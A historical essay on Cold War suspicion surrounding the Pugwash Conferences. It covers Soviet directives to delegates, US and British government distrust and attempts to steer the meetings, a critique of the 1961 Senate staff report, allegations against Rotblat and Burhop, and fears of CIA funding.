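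Topchiev told the Academy that the Vienna Declaration of 1958 had caused major disagreement and that the Soviet view had prevailed over forceful opposition, in both form and wording. But he was reporting to the people who had given him his instructions. According to Rubinson, the declaration grew out of a list of eleven shared beliefs drafted by Rabinowitch, an American. In Lüscher's summary, the participants agreed that nuclear weapons endanger all mankind and use up resources that should go into peaceful nuclear research. Few Western physicists at the conference would have needed Soviet persuasion to accept that. The Academy had also wanted the conference to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East, but Lüscher's summary includes no such condemnation. Topchiev probably won some arguments about phrasing but did not get the condemnation he had been told to seek over Lebanon.

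The declaration did not restrain his government either. Ten days after the scientists presented it to the press in Vienna, Khrushchev ended the halt in Soviet nuclear tests that he had announced in March. The United States and Britain had continued testing in the meantime.

The quarrel with Washington began over the conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, in September 1964. The American government was then promoting a multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO countries would jointly own and crew. Moscow strongly opposed it, partly because West Germany would have had a share. The Continuing Committee mentioned in a press release that one of the conference's working groups had unanimously opposed the plan too.

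Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who chaired the American Pugwash group, sent the conference papers to the State Department as usual. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, replied on 1 December. He called the conference "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies and a tendentious criticism of US policies", and he doubted that the whole exercise was useful. Ten days later, Herbert Scoville of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that the Soviets could use such statements as propaganda.

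Feld told colleagues that Thompson's letter was unfair and showed "an unexpected hostility, if not paranoia". The geneticist Bentley Glass denied that the Russians had twisted American opinion. He thought the State and Defense Departments were overestimating how much Americans supported the force. Frank Long of Cornell University admitted that the release had been "rather hard on the American position" but did not think it was serious.

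Feld replied to Thompson on December 31, urging him to stop seeing Pugwash as almost entirely part of a propaganda duel. The Soviets might occasionally gain a small advantage, he wrote, but this was "a small price to pay" for the chance to discuss important issues with some of the best minds and most influential scientists in Eastern Europe.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg thought Feld was dismissing the complaint too quickly. He reminded Feld of a conference where the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully" presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording. He also raised a risk that Feld had overlooked, which was that the State Department might lose interest in Pugwash. Weinberg argued that the meetings were most useful for trying out ideas that the department was discussing but had not yet adopted. Without the department's interest, the Americans would have much less to offer the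 Russians, however good the conversation was.

Feld took the complaint more seriously at the next conference, in Venice in the spring of 1965. The United States was sending combat troops to Vietnam, and Rotblat expected the Russians to ask for a public statement about the war. He did not object to one, but he asked Feld beforehand whether it would damage Pugwash in America. Feld later told Rabinowitch that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, because many people in Washington regarded Venice as a test. Thompson still complained that the statements were too critical of the United States and did not criticize the Soviet Union at all. He warned that the government would probably not be sympathetic to future meetings unless the scientists balanced their statements or stopped making them.

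The Venice letters complicate Thompson's picture of a conference under Soviet influence. They show an American adjusting what he said because he feared his own government's reaction, a mild version of what critics accused the Soviets of doing. Feld also mentioned to Rabinowitch that the statements caused problems for the Soviet scientists. He does not seem to have told the State Department, although this would have been one of his better arguments, because if Moscow had simply dictated the texts, they should not have got its own scientists into trouble.

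The evidence for Soviet influence is stronger for the 1967 conference in Ronneby, Sweden. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, objected to a "one-sided" statement by the Continuing Committee. He understood that the American participants regarded it as "bacon" for the Soviets to bring home. If Kohler was right, the Americans had knowingly allowed a slanted text so that their Soviet colleagues would have something to show for the trip.

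This makes Feld's "small price" easier to defend, because the statements may have helped keep the Soviet scientists coming. Kohler thought Pugwash could do without them. That September, Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, had warned the American organisers that Pugwash would lose all its value if it got a reputation as a Communist front. As a compromise, he advised them to speak very frankly to the Soviets before the next conference and to confine the polemics to the plenary session, so that the working groups could get on with their prepared papers. Rubinson could not establish whether anyone took the advice.

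### Vietnam and Czechoslovakia

In August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and soon afterwards Pugwash met in Nice. Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist, argued in a report that year that the invasion and the Vietnam War were harming efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He demanded, "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia."

Judging from Rubinson's account, the conference statement was less even-handed. It called the complete withdrawal of American forces from Vietnam a necessary condition for peace, but Rubinson reports no equivalent demand that Soviet troops leave Czechoslovakia.

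On several of the disputed subjects, Western scientists held the same view as the Soviets for reasons of their own. Thompson argued that the Soviets must have produced the text because it matched Soviet policy, but that match alone does not show that Soviet participants wrote or even steered such statements.

The working group at Karlovy Vary unanimously opposed the multilateral force, so any Western members agreed with the Soviets on this point. The United States itself dropped the plan soon afterwards. Czechoslovak party officials strongly criticized their own delegation's report on the conference, and evidently did not see the conference as a triumph for the Communist side.

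Many Western scientists harshly criticised American policy on Vietnam. Russell went much further than Pugwash ever did and helped to organise a mock trial of President Johnson. Rabinowitch told Feld that Pugwash had long been "much too tame" for Russell. Even the demand for full disarmament, a staple of Soviet policy, had respectable American supporters. In 1962 Senator Jennings Randolph, a Democrat from West Virginia, praised that year's Pugwash statement that full disarmament was "realistic and urgent".

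A fairer test is to imagine the same meetings without Soviet participants. Western scientists would probably still have criticized the multilateral force and the war in Vietnam, and they would probably also have condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia. If so, Soviet influence mainly affected what the statements left out.

The rule for adopting statements may explain this. Russell told Topchiev in Chirk in 1956 that the conference would pass its resolutions unanimously. Such a rule lets each side strike out criticism of its own government. The Soviet participants' instructions required them to do so, while Westerners who disliked the war in Vietnam had no wish to. The texts would then have favoured Moscow even without manipulation, because only the Western side brought open critics of its own government.

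This explanation is partly conjecture, since the letters Rubinson quotes are mostly about finished statements and contain little about how people drafted them. If it is right, Thompson noticed the bias but misjudged its cause, and replacing the Soviet participants with more agreeable ones would have made little difference as long as they too had to go home to Moscow.

### "Active measures", 1980–82

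By 1980 American officials were using a new name for Soviet propaganda, "active measures", which was the Soviet term for operations to influence opinion and policy abroad. Romerstein, who had investigated Soviet operations for the US Congress for eighteen years, applied the term to both open and secret methods in *The World Peace Council and Soviet Active Measures*. Under this definition, a signed article in a Soviet newspaper and a forged American document could both be active measures, so the label does not establish that a group involved in them was a front.

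In February 1980 the House intelligence committee released a report by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980) summarised it as an account of forged documents and secret propaganda meant to discredit the United States among its allies. Congress was then debating whether to give the CIA more freedom to run its own covert operations, so the agency had an interest in publicising Soviet ones, although that does not make its findings false.

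Later accounts of Pugwash have cited this material as evidence that Soviet delegates used the conferences to promote Soviet propaganda. That is true of the early conferences, and the Academy's 1958 directives are better evidence for it than an intelligence summary would be. But evidence of what the delegates were trying to do does not establish that they succeeded or that Moscow controlled the conferences.

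Repetition made the evidence from these hearings look more plentiful than it was. *Newsweek* later ran its own "Dirty Tricks" article, which appeared to include an interview with a CIA officer about forgeries. According to an internal CIA memorandum, the article came almost entirely from the committee's open hearings of 6 and 19 February 1980. A reader of both magazines might have mistaken one source for two.

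The committee held further hearings behind closed doors in July 1982 and released most of the testimony in November. A memorandum at the Reagan Library quotes Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence, calling the World Peace Council the largest and most active Soviet front organisation. That charge was well founded, since the Soviet Union funded the council, but the fact that both bodies opposed nuclear weapons does not show that Pugwash was also a front.

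Some politicians were less careful about such distinctions. In September 1982 Senator Jeremiah Denton of Alabama objected to a resolution for a national peace day because of the women's group behind it, Peace Links. His speech, from the Congressional Record, is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). Denton said that two organisations on the group's advisory council had known links to Soviet fronts, and he called two others radical and left-wing. The four did not include Pugwash or the Federation of American Scientists, another council member, which atomic scientists had founded in 1945.

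Denton said that Peace Links lent itself to Soviet exploitation, "however unwittingly", but he did not accuse it of taking orders. Critics had said much the same about the Americans in Pugwash since the Senate report of 1961. This charge is almost impossible to refute, because any group that wants something the Soviet government also wants is open to exploitation in this sense, whoever runs it.

The popular version of the charge against Pugwash went much further. *The Pugwash Connection*, written after the thirtieth conference and published on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, singles out the Moscow conference of 1960 because Jerome Wiesner and other Americans who attended soon became senior officials under Kennedy. It claims that they designed a policy of unilateral American disarmament there. Wiesner did attend and did become Kennedy's science adviser, but the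 United States went on building nuclear weapons, and the test ban he worked for bound the Soviet Union as well. The article also wrongly describes the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the only American publication to report on the conferences. If that were true, Soviet propaganda would have reached very few Americans through them.

Pugwash tried to limit what anyone could claim in its name. It told readers of its July 1981 newsletter that conference reports represented the views of the individuals who attended (Pugwash, 1981). A notice like this might have helped with the working group at Karlovy Vary, whose opinion reached the press through the Continuing Committee, but it could not have stopped *Pravda* from quoting whatever it liked.

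Western critics called Pugwash a Soviet front, while hard-liners in Moscow said it served Western imperialism. Accusations from both sides do not prove that an organisation is independent, but the financial accounts offer some evidence on the question. In 1964 the Soviet Academy gave the London office $3,000 in Western currency and a credit of 5,000 roubles, most of which, Feld noted, nobody could use. The American group, which was struggling to pay its own travel bills, sent $3,900.

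## Why did Western governments distrust the participants, and what did they do?

Many of the complaints American officials made about Pugwash in the 1960s first appeared in a Senate document. In May 1961 the Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist influence in the United States, released a 139-page staff analysis of the conferences. Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, was behind it. Rubinson thinks Dodd wanted to ensure that nobody in power took Pugwash seriously.

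The staff had poor sources. According to Rubinson, they worked from friendly articles in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*, an American Communist newspaper. They concluded that the Western scientists sometimes argued strongly but were no match for the Communists.

Later that year, the Federation of American Scientists printed all fifteen of the staff's conclusions in its newsletter without comment and told readers where to buy the full text for 40 cents. On the same page, it passed on complaints about another security measure, which would have made the FBI investigate everyone on the payroll of the planned disarmament agency. So the editors were willing to criticise Washington's security rules, and they may have expected readers to recognise the faults in Dodd's report without help.

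Historians have since read enough of the Soviet and Western papers to check the conclusions one by one.

| What the staff concluded in 1961 | How it stands up |
|---|---|
| 1. Some of the founders had long supported Communist causes, and one was a leading French Communist. | Correct. Joliot-Curie and Burhop probably did more than the staff knew. But Rotblat and Rabinowitch had planned a conference independently of them. |
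| 2. Some sponsors were persistently hostile to the United States. | A fair description of some of Eaton's public statements, but guilt by association when applied to the scientists. |
| 3. The Soviet government approved the conferences, and the Academy of Sciences chose the delegates under party discipline. | Correct, and too mild. The party leadership approved the names itself, and the delegates carried written directives. |
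| 4. The conferences depended on money from Eaton, who sympathised with Soviet policies. | True in 1957 but out of date by 1961. The organisers had raised most of the money for Kitzbühel elsewhere and declined even Eaton's secretarial help for Moscow, as the Federation of American Scientists had reported. |
| 5. The Soviet side included disciplined party and military men with far more political experience than the Americans, who came merely as individual scientists. | Half right. Topchiev was a seasoned party man, but Jerome Wiesner sat on the American president's own scientific advisory committee. |
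| 6. The Soviet delegates tried to put scientists' international duties above their duty to their own government, and pressed for unanimity. (The staff added that this might not apply to the Moscow conference.) | Mostly wrong. Russell and the other Western founders supplied both the appeal to a common loyalty and the rule of unanimity. |
| 7. The Soviet delegation sought ideological leadership. | Correct about the aim. The directives of 1958 told delegates to "mobilize scientists". |
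| 8. Moscow used the conferences to discredit American nuclear policy and win approval for its own. | Correct about the aim, but there is little sign of success in the United States. |
| 9. The Soviet government gave flattering honours to Eaton and some of the American scientists. | Correct about Eaton, who won the Lenin Peace Prize. The prize proves nothing about the scientists he paid for. |
| 10. Russell and the Soviet delegation set a tone that weakened American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression. | Unsupported. After the Moscow conference the Soviet delegates complained to their superiors about the Americans' accusations. |
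| 11. The Soviet delegates and others used the meetings to put pressure on American nuclear policy. | Correct, but influencing governments was the purpose of Pugwash, and the Americans hoped to influence Moscow's. |
| 12. The proceedings were secret in the United States, although Khrushchev received them. | Half right. The discussions were private by design, but by 1964 the American group was routinely sending conference papers to the State Department. |
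| 13. The conferences opened doors to delegations from Communist states that Washington did not recognise. | True up to a point. East German scientists still had trouble getting to meetings in NATO countries. |
| 14. The Soviet press and the American Communist press were uniformly sympathetic. | Broadly correct, and no surprise, since the party had ordered the Soviet coverage. |
| 15. The Americans did not understand how Communism worked in science or how the Soviet Academy answered to the party. | Exaggerated. Weisskopf took it for granted that Soviet delegates presented their government's position, though few Americans can have known about the directives. |

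The staff judged Moscow's aims mostly correctly but were mostly wrong about the Americans because they relied on sources such as Communist newspapers. These were a good guide to what the party hoped to gain from a conference, but their reporters knew no more than anyone else about what happened in private.

American scientists were also less naive than the last conclusion implies. In an early survey by Rabinowitch, 13 of the 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who replied opposed the meetings. He attributed their opposition to distrust of Soviet intentions and doubts that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament.

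People continued to suspect Pugwash participants because of their associations after the report. In 1966 the president of Cornell University passed on a story from Italian friends who had seen a poster for a Pugwash meeting and concluded that "the Commies" had taken over. Bernard Feld went through the speakers one at a time. He described one as "a longtime thorn in the side of the Communists" and wrote that only a Polish intellectual was certainly a Communist.

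### Effects in Washington

Officials were suspicious of Pugwash scientists before Dodd's report. In July 1958 the French scientist Michel Magat had invitations to speak at a radiation conference in Vermont and to two American chemical companies, but American officials delayed his visa until it was too late to travel. They had refused him a visa in 1952 for what he called his "pacifist activities", and he suspected that the delay was connected to that refusal. Magat asked Rabinowitch whether it was proper to hold international conferences in the United States if people like him could not get in. Pugwash met in Vermont in 1961 but did not return to the United States until 1970.

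Some doubters had no obvious objection to the participants' politics. When Rabinowitch tried to persuade George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, of the conferences' value in March 1960, Kistiakowsky replied that he was not at all sure of it. Rubinson sees no clear sign that Kistiakowsky was worried about Communism.

Dodd's report did no visible damage at first. President Kennedy, whom Wiesner now advised, sent the conferences his greetings. But in 1963 the Senate held hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Conservative senators said that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner at the 1960 Moscow conference and that the Soviet Union had been planning tests all along.

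The senators had some reason to be angry. Wiesner had come back from Moscow and told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again. But Rubinson cites no evidence that the scientists in Moscow knew what their government would do nine months later. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, defended the treaty by saying it did not rest on trust. If he was right, senators could support it whether or not anyone had lied to Wiesner.

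Pugwash lost more official support under Lyndon Johnson. He sent a greeting to the conference in India in January 1964, but the White House refused to send another that September, when Wiesner and Paul Doty cabled from Karlovy Vary to ask for one. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. The real reason appears in a handwritten note to Bundy from a State Department official, who warned that a message could hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery".

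Rubinson doubts that Johnson had much to fear, because he found no comments on Pugwash in the Congressional Record for 1963 or 1964. But the staff of Dodd's Senate Internal Security Subcommittee produced a 107-page sequel, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), which examined the movement as of October that year and discussed Soviet attempts to influence its work on disarmament. They were probably already working on it when the cable arrived, so the official who wrote to Bundy had a point, whether or not anyone in the White House knew about the sequel.

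Johnson was afraid of Dodd, whom he had put in charge of the subcommittee when he led the Senate. He once said that he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on Communism. But he also disliked taking advice on foreign policy from scientists, and many of them soon turned against his war in Vietnam. These other reasons may explain why the snubs continued after he won the 1964 election by a landslide. The White House even refused to send a greeting to the conference in Addis Ababa, which was about science in developing countries and, as Feld complained, hardly controversial.

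It is harder to show that suspicion of Communism cost Pugwash money. The American group approached about thirty foundations in 1963. Feld called fifteen of them "flops", and seven of the nine still considering a proposal later said no. The geochemist Harrison Brown, one of the group's leaders, described the larger foundations as "jittery and reluctant to help".

Foundations gave more mundane reasons for not funding the conferences. The Rockefeller Foundation said it did not pay for conferences, and the Sloan Foundation had other projects to fund first. By 1965 Feld found that most of the group's old supporters were spending their money on civil rights. The clearest political pressure came from the Ford Foundation, whose representatives said in 1960 that they would pay for the next conference only if more "reliable" people, such as Doty, replaced Rabinowitch. Ford paid even though the group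 kept Rabinowitch.

The indirect harm is easier to see in the American group's finances. Eaton was generous, but his politics embarrassed the group so much that it stopped taking his money in the early 1960s. For several years it had to get by on about half of the $50,000 a year it thought it needed, and some of that came in $25 gifts from former participants. In 1967, however, the group's organisers asked Eaton for $10,000 towards the Ronneby conference.

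### The dossier on Rotblat

American officers had suspected Rotblat of spying for the Soviet Union long before Pugwash existed. The main source for this is *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article Rotblat published some forty years later. Towards the end of 1944, he asked to leave Los Alamos. James Chadwick, who led the British team there, passed on the request and then told Rotblat that the intelligence chief had shown him a thick dossier. According to the dossier, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the atomic bomb.

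Rotblat had in fact been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, whom the Nuclear Museum identifies as Elspeth Bobbs. Chadwick had given him permission, but the visits still broke a security rule. The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat* quotes an unpublished article in which Rotblat wrote that they discussed literature, the war and his wife, who was trapped in Poland, but never the bomb. He suspected that an eavesdropper, probably a janitor who knew little English, had made up the parts he did not understand.

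The agents had included dates in the dossier, which allowed Rotblat to show that some of the conversations in it were invented. By his account, the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. On the journey home, a box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared between Washington and New York. According to the Nuclear Museum, some people suspect that Captain Peer de Silva, the security chief at Los Alamos, took it. If he did, the army was less sure of Rotblat's innocence than it had told him.

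Rotblat had a strong motive to say that the charge had collapsed, and other parts of his story have not held up well. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) points out that some of his own papers are inconsistent with his account of Los Alamos. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Andrew Brown (2025) calls his departure "far more complicated" than the moral stand he described, though no less noble. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports Brown's argument that Rotblat did not simply resign. In Brown's account, Chadwick was trying to settle a quarrel with the Americans over foreign scientists by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship.

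Brown and Wellerstein question why Rotblat left, but neither suggests that he was a spy. His British colleagues' later actions are the best evidence in his favour. Chadwick, who had seen the dossier and evidently did not believe it, wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool to collate the nuclear data that scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. For some years Rotblat also taught physics to people he knew would work on Britain's own atomic programme.

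Trust of this kind does not prove loyalty. The British team at Los Alamos included a Soviet spy, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had received security clearance despite doubts at MI5, Britain's domestic security service. MI5 eventually found evidence against Fuchs, but no comparable evidence has appeared against Rotblat.

### MI5 and the founders

Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 brought trouble for many British scientists who had done nothing wrong. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, describe how MI5 increased its surveillance of atomic scientists, especially those who were foreign-born or left-wing. After the war it tapped the telephones of organisations including the Atomic Scientists' Association, which Rotblat had helped to set up. In July 1951 the government cancelled Eric Burhop's passport shortly before he was due to visit the Soviet Union.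 He got a new one on condition that he consult the Foreign Office before travelling to the Soviet bloc. In 1953 the Foreign Office withdrew Cecil Powell's invitation to lecture in Germany because of his links with the peace movement.

These measures targeted individuals and came several years before the first conference. But they meant that officials already had doubts about Burhop and Powell when the two began to organise Pugwash.

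The suspicion of Burhop was more serious than anything in Dodd's report because, if it was right, an organiser of the first Pugwash conference had worked for Moscow. CNN (2019) reviewed British and Australian surveillance records and reported that the British security services suspected him of spying but never questioned or arrested him. They may have preferred to leave him alone after several embarrassing defections. Because they never questioned him, he had no chance to answer their suspicions.

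Rotblat worried the government for a different reason. After the Bikini test of 1954, he used a Japanese scientist's analysis of the fallout to work out that the bomb was far more powerful and dirtier than he had told television viewers. Brown writes that his report became public just as the cabinet was secretly deciding to build hydrogen bombs. Ministers feared that the Americans would take the report for another leak by a veteran of the Manhattan Project, although Rotblat had used no secret information.

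### How the Foreign Office tried to steer Pugwash

At first the Foreign Office regarded the conferences as little better than Communist front gatherings. History News Network's *The Political Rehabilitation of Joseph Rotblat*, which draws on formerly secret British files, reports that officials first tried to encourage scepticism about the 1958 Lac Beauport conference. Rotblat then unwittingly gave them a better method when he asked the physicist John Cockcroft, a member of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, whom to invite. Cockcroft consulted the Foreign Office, and together they arranged for a firm supporter of the government's position to attend.

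A diplomat reported that the conference had gone "not too unsuccessfully from our point of view". The Foreign Office still expected the next one, in Austria, to be more dangerous, partly because Russell and Rotblat were organising it. When Rotblat invited Cockcroft to join the advisory body of the British Pugwash committee, officials told him to accept so that he could help stop the Communists exploiting Pugwash for propaganda. In the summer of 1960 they urged Cockcroft to find more politically reliable scientists for the Moscow conference.

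By then British officials hoped to take Pugwash over. One thought it would be "most helpful" if the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, sponsored the British participants and the existing committee closed as a result. The plan failed, and Rotblat also resisted the government's proposed topics and its suggestion to invite more officials. In October 1963 an official complained that it was difficult to get Rotblat to pay any attention to the Foreign Office. The official wanted a new organiser for the British delegation but saw little hope of finding one.

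Like the Central Committee in Moscow, British officials picked dependable people and expected them to defend government policy, but they had less power. A Soviet scientist whom the party rejected stayed at home, whereas Rotblat could invite people the Foreign Office had not suggested and ignore its advice about the agenda.

British officials meanwhile came to like the conferences even though they could not control them. A defence ministry official called Pugwash "a very respectable organization" in January 1962. When the Home Office (the interior ministry) objected that Pugwash was still a dirty word, the Foreign Office replied that it now had "official blessing". Diplomats reasoned that Soviet experts might learn something useful and that British scientists were unlikely to propose anything embarrassing. They thought such a conference might even prepare the way for a breakthrough in negotiations.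 In 1964 the government made Rotblat a Commander of the British Empire for his work on Pugwash.

The blessing came with a little money. In 1962 the Foreign Office gave Pugwash two sums of £500 through Cockcroft, according to a note by Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser (*Pugwash, 5/3/68*, 1968, Zuckerman Archive). This is presumably the £1,000 for that year's conference that another official, Press, mentions in a later minute (*Minute, R. Press to SZ, 29/4/68*, 1968). Press had spoken to Rotblat, who confirmed that no foreign government contributed to the central office. Press explained that countries that hosted a conference did help to pay for it, though the money never came directly from a government.

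That was true only in a formal sense. The Foreign Office's £1,000 did not come "directly" from the government because Cockcroft had handled it. The Soviet Academy, which sent the $3,000 in 1964, was not a government either, but it answered to one. The two gifts were worth almost the same at the exchange rate of the time. Neither was large enough to buy control, but if Western participants wanted to know about the Academy's contribution, Soviet participants could fairly have asked about the money Cockcroft handled.

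In 1968 Pugwash was again short of money, and its British supporters planned an appeal in memory of Cockcroft, who had died the previous year. Press had already warned Zuckerman, in *Minute, R. Press to SZ, 5/2/68* (1968), that any request for public funds would meet "a good deal of resistance", mainly from the Treasury. According to the Zuckerman Archive's *Pugwash, 1/4/68* (1968), Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, promised to match in sterling whatever the British raised.

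The offer may have been generous, but because the British government was unwilling to pay, it could have made a Soviet state body one of the London office's largest donors. In December 1968 the minister Fred Mulley allowed Zuckerman to support the appeal as long as Pugwash did not take this as a promise of government money (*Letter, Fred Mulley to SZ, 16/12/68*). Zuckerman passed the condition on to Rotblat.

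### The CIA scare

Some people in Pugwash were more worried about Washington than about Moscow. When the Continuing Committee considered starting a journal in 1962, its British publicity officer, Wayland Young, asked whether an American publisher would be more open to political pressure than a British one. Eaton claimed in 1966 that some anti-communist scientists in Pugwash had ties to the CIA. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had attended four conferences, alleged that Pugwash had taken $100,000 from the agency in 1961. Rubinson found that Pauling had no evidence for this.

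The American government tried to influence its scientists. According to British Foreign Office minutes of February 1965, the State Department "discreetly" briefed American participants but sent no official representative, so that it could more easily disown a conference that went badly. The department had also considered cutting off funds if Pugwash kept issuing anti-Western statements. Two years earlier, the British had asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views at the conference in Dubrovnik. They learned that Washington was relaxed about it and mainly hoped the scientists would drop disarmament for safer subjects, such as development in the Third World.

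The State Department's briefings were much less intrusive than the Soviet directives. Nothing in Rubinson's account suggests that Americans had to follow the department's line, or report whether they had, to be allowed to travel again. But because the briefings were secret, foreign colleagues could not easily tell how much the department had asked of the Americans, and an ordinary conversation with a diplomat looked more sinister than it probably was.

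In February 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly funded student, academic, labour and other organisations at home and abroad for years. Feld assured Rabinowitch and Frank Long that Pugwash could not have received any of the money, even by accident, because the foundations the agency had used as fronts were among the many that had turned him down. He joked that the CIA "clearly thought us either too unreliable or too ineffectual for ...".

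Rabinowitch was less certain, because he remembered that the group might have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund. That charity had passed on CIA money, though the grant may have come before it began doing so. He knew of no attempt by the agency to influence Pugwash. Even if the grant came from the CIA, it was a small part of the group's income, and Rubinson describes the claim that Pugwash was a CIA puppet as false.

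Fear of CIA infiltration still affected how the group behaved. Feld wrote to Rotblat of a "narrow escape from CIA infiltration" and promised to keep the list of American participants clean. Another colleague recalled that they had once turned down a man said to live entirely on CIA money. In 1968 the arms control specialist Jeremy Stone felt he had to write to Feld to deny that he worked for the agency, and Feld replied that he had never suspected him of it.

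Rubinson notes that the Americans took the accusation of CIA funding far more seriously than the older one about Communism. They had good reason to, since few of their colleagues abroad would have cared what Senator Dodd thought of them, but colleagues who believed the CIA was paying for the group would have stopped talking freely to its members.

### Access and trust

The American group depended on its connections in Washington. After the Lac Beauport conference in 1958, Wiesner reported directly to the president's scientific advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. He later wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to his work for a test ban under Kennedy, and had given him information he could not otherwise have had. Wiesner was the ideal person to talk to for a Soviet participant who wanted his arguments to reach the White House, for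 much the same reason that Weisskopf valued Soviet delegates who were close to power.

The same connections gave Washington leverage over the group. Feld welcomed suggestions from the State Department, but he told colleagues in 1967 that he would be "vastly disturbed" if it tried to use Pugwash as a front for official policy. He worried about future grants from the government, the National Academy of Sciences and the Ford Foundation. Harrison Brown and Frederick Seitz, senior figures in both the National Academy and Pugwash, wanted some influence over the political behaviour of the American participants. Rabinowitch expected them to fail, for instance if they tried to keep out critics of the Vietnam War.

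Governments that kept their distance could also discourage new exchanges. In 1966 one of Feld's colleagues at MIT proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists. Feld found the idea interesting but expected the US government to oppose it, which would scare off the Ford and Rockefeller foundations. He could suggest little except holding the meetings in another country, such as France or Romania.

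Feld adjusted his behaviour at Venice in 1965 because he thought Washington was watching. The American group also never chose to give up its political influence, since it kept asking the White House for greetings after Johnson had begun to refuse them. Rubinson is therefore a little too generous in concluding that the group gave up influence to keep its independence and came through the period with its integrity intact.

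Rotblat wanted those greetings as well. Before Venice he urged Feld to get a message from Johnson, because people would take a second silence to mean that the American establishment had withdrawn its support. Yet Khrushchev's telegram to Kitzbühel in 1958 had only confirmed some Westerners' doubts about the Soviet scientists.

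## How did Rotblat protect the conferences, and what did he leave unsaid?

Rotblat and the other organisers decided whom to invite, whose money to take and what to tell the press, though Rotblat could not make President Johnson send a greeting. Kraft and Sachse (2020) write in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, the collection that contains Lüscher's and Rubinson's studies, that the organisers had to watch for manipulation by Moscow while Western critics called them Communist stooges. The organisers took most of their precautions against this criticism, trying to make Pugwash look less Communist to American newspaper readers. They did much less about Moscow's hold over the Soviet participants, which they had little power to change.

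### Whom to invite

The first conference had more participants from the West than from communist countries. McMaster University counts seven Americans among the 22 accredited participants, against three Soviets, one Chinese and one Pole. But a critic could still say that the Westerners all shared the same politics, so the organisers also tried to include scientists from left to right, which was not easy. When Russell asked the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had signed the manifesto, to recruit scientists with a "western outlook", Muller replied that he was too left-wing for the job.

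By May 1959 Rabinowitch wanted to invite Edward Bullard, a geophysicist who had led the British delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, and Anthony Buzzard, a retired admiral who had run British naval intelligence. He also wanted Americans like Amrom Katz, a strategist at the RAND Corporation. Such men were hard to call fellow travellers, and they could put an argument to government officials. He told Rotblat that the private meetings could do without the "Powells, Paulings, or even Harrison Browns", although Powell was a founder of Pugwash and sat with him on the Continuing Committee.

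The first persecuted scientist whom Pugwash decided not to defend under this policy was an American, Linus Pauling. In 1960 he refused to tell Senator Dodd's subcommittee who had helped him campaign against nuclear tests. In June Topchiev asked the Continuing Committee to send Pauling a message of support, but the committee declined. Topchiev had little to lose by asking, since a Senate inquiry that hounded a Nobel laureate was useful material for *Pravda*. In September Jerome Wiesner said that Pauling would bring unfavourable publicity and should stay away from the Moscow conference.

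### Burhop and the Federation

Rotblat was just as careful about money from the left. In 1956, when the organisers needed £8,000 for the planned meeting in India, he refused £500 from the World Federation of Scientific Workers because he thought any mention of the Federation would keep the Americans away, or at least Rabinowitch. Eric Burhop, who was doing much of the work, thought the meeting had no better than an even chance of taking place, and complained that Rotblat's attitude was losing them opportunities to raise money.

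Burhop later kept his name off the closing statement of the first conference. He told Pierre Biquard, Joliot-Curie's deputy, that this was "entirely my own decision". Rotblat (1998) gives a slightly different account in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, the text of his Bertrand Russell Peace Lecture, where he says Russell was afraid that Burhop's involvement might harm the project. Both could be true, because someone who knows that his colleagues are nervous may offer to withdraw before they ask.

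Burhop was less happy with the article on the conference that Rabinowitch later published in the *Bulletin*, which mentioned several organisations but left out the Federation. He accepted that the Americans would not have come if they had known of its part beforehand. But he thought the Federation's members in China, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union would not understand the omission, and he wondered how far he and his friends were "justified in belittling the role of the Federation".

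He was right to wonder. Pugwash was hiding a Communist contribution to avoid suspicion that Communists secretly controlled it. The Federation did not control the conference, so the concealment did not make Pugwash a front, but it was risky. If Dodd's staff had found out how much Burhop had done, they would have had better evidence than anything they took from the *Daily Worker*.

### Avoiding "peace"

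The organisers also tried to avoid the word "peace", because Western readers associated it with Soviet propaganda, but they were not consistent. In his memorandum for the committee's first meeting, in December 1957, Rotblat hoped to make the scientists a "strong force for peace", and the Vienna Declaration had a section on technology in the service of peace.

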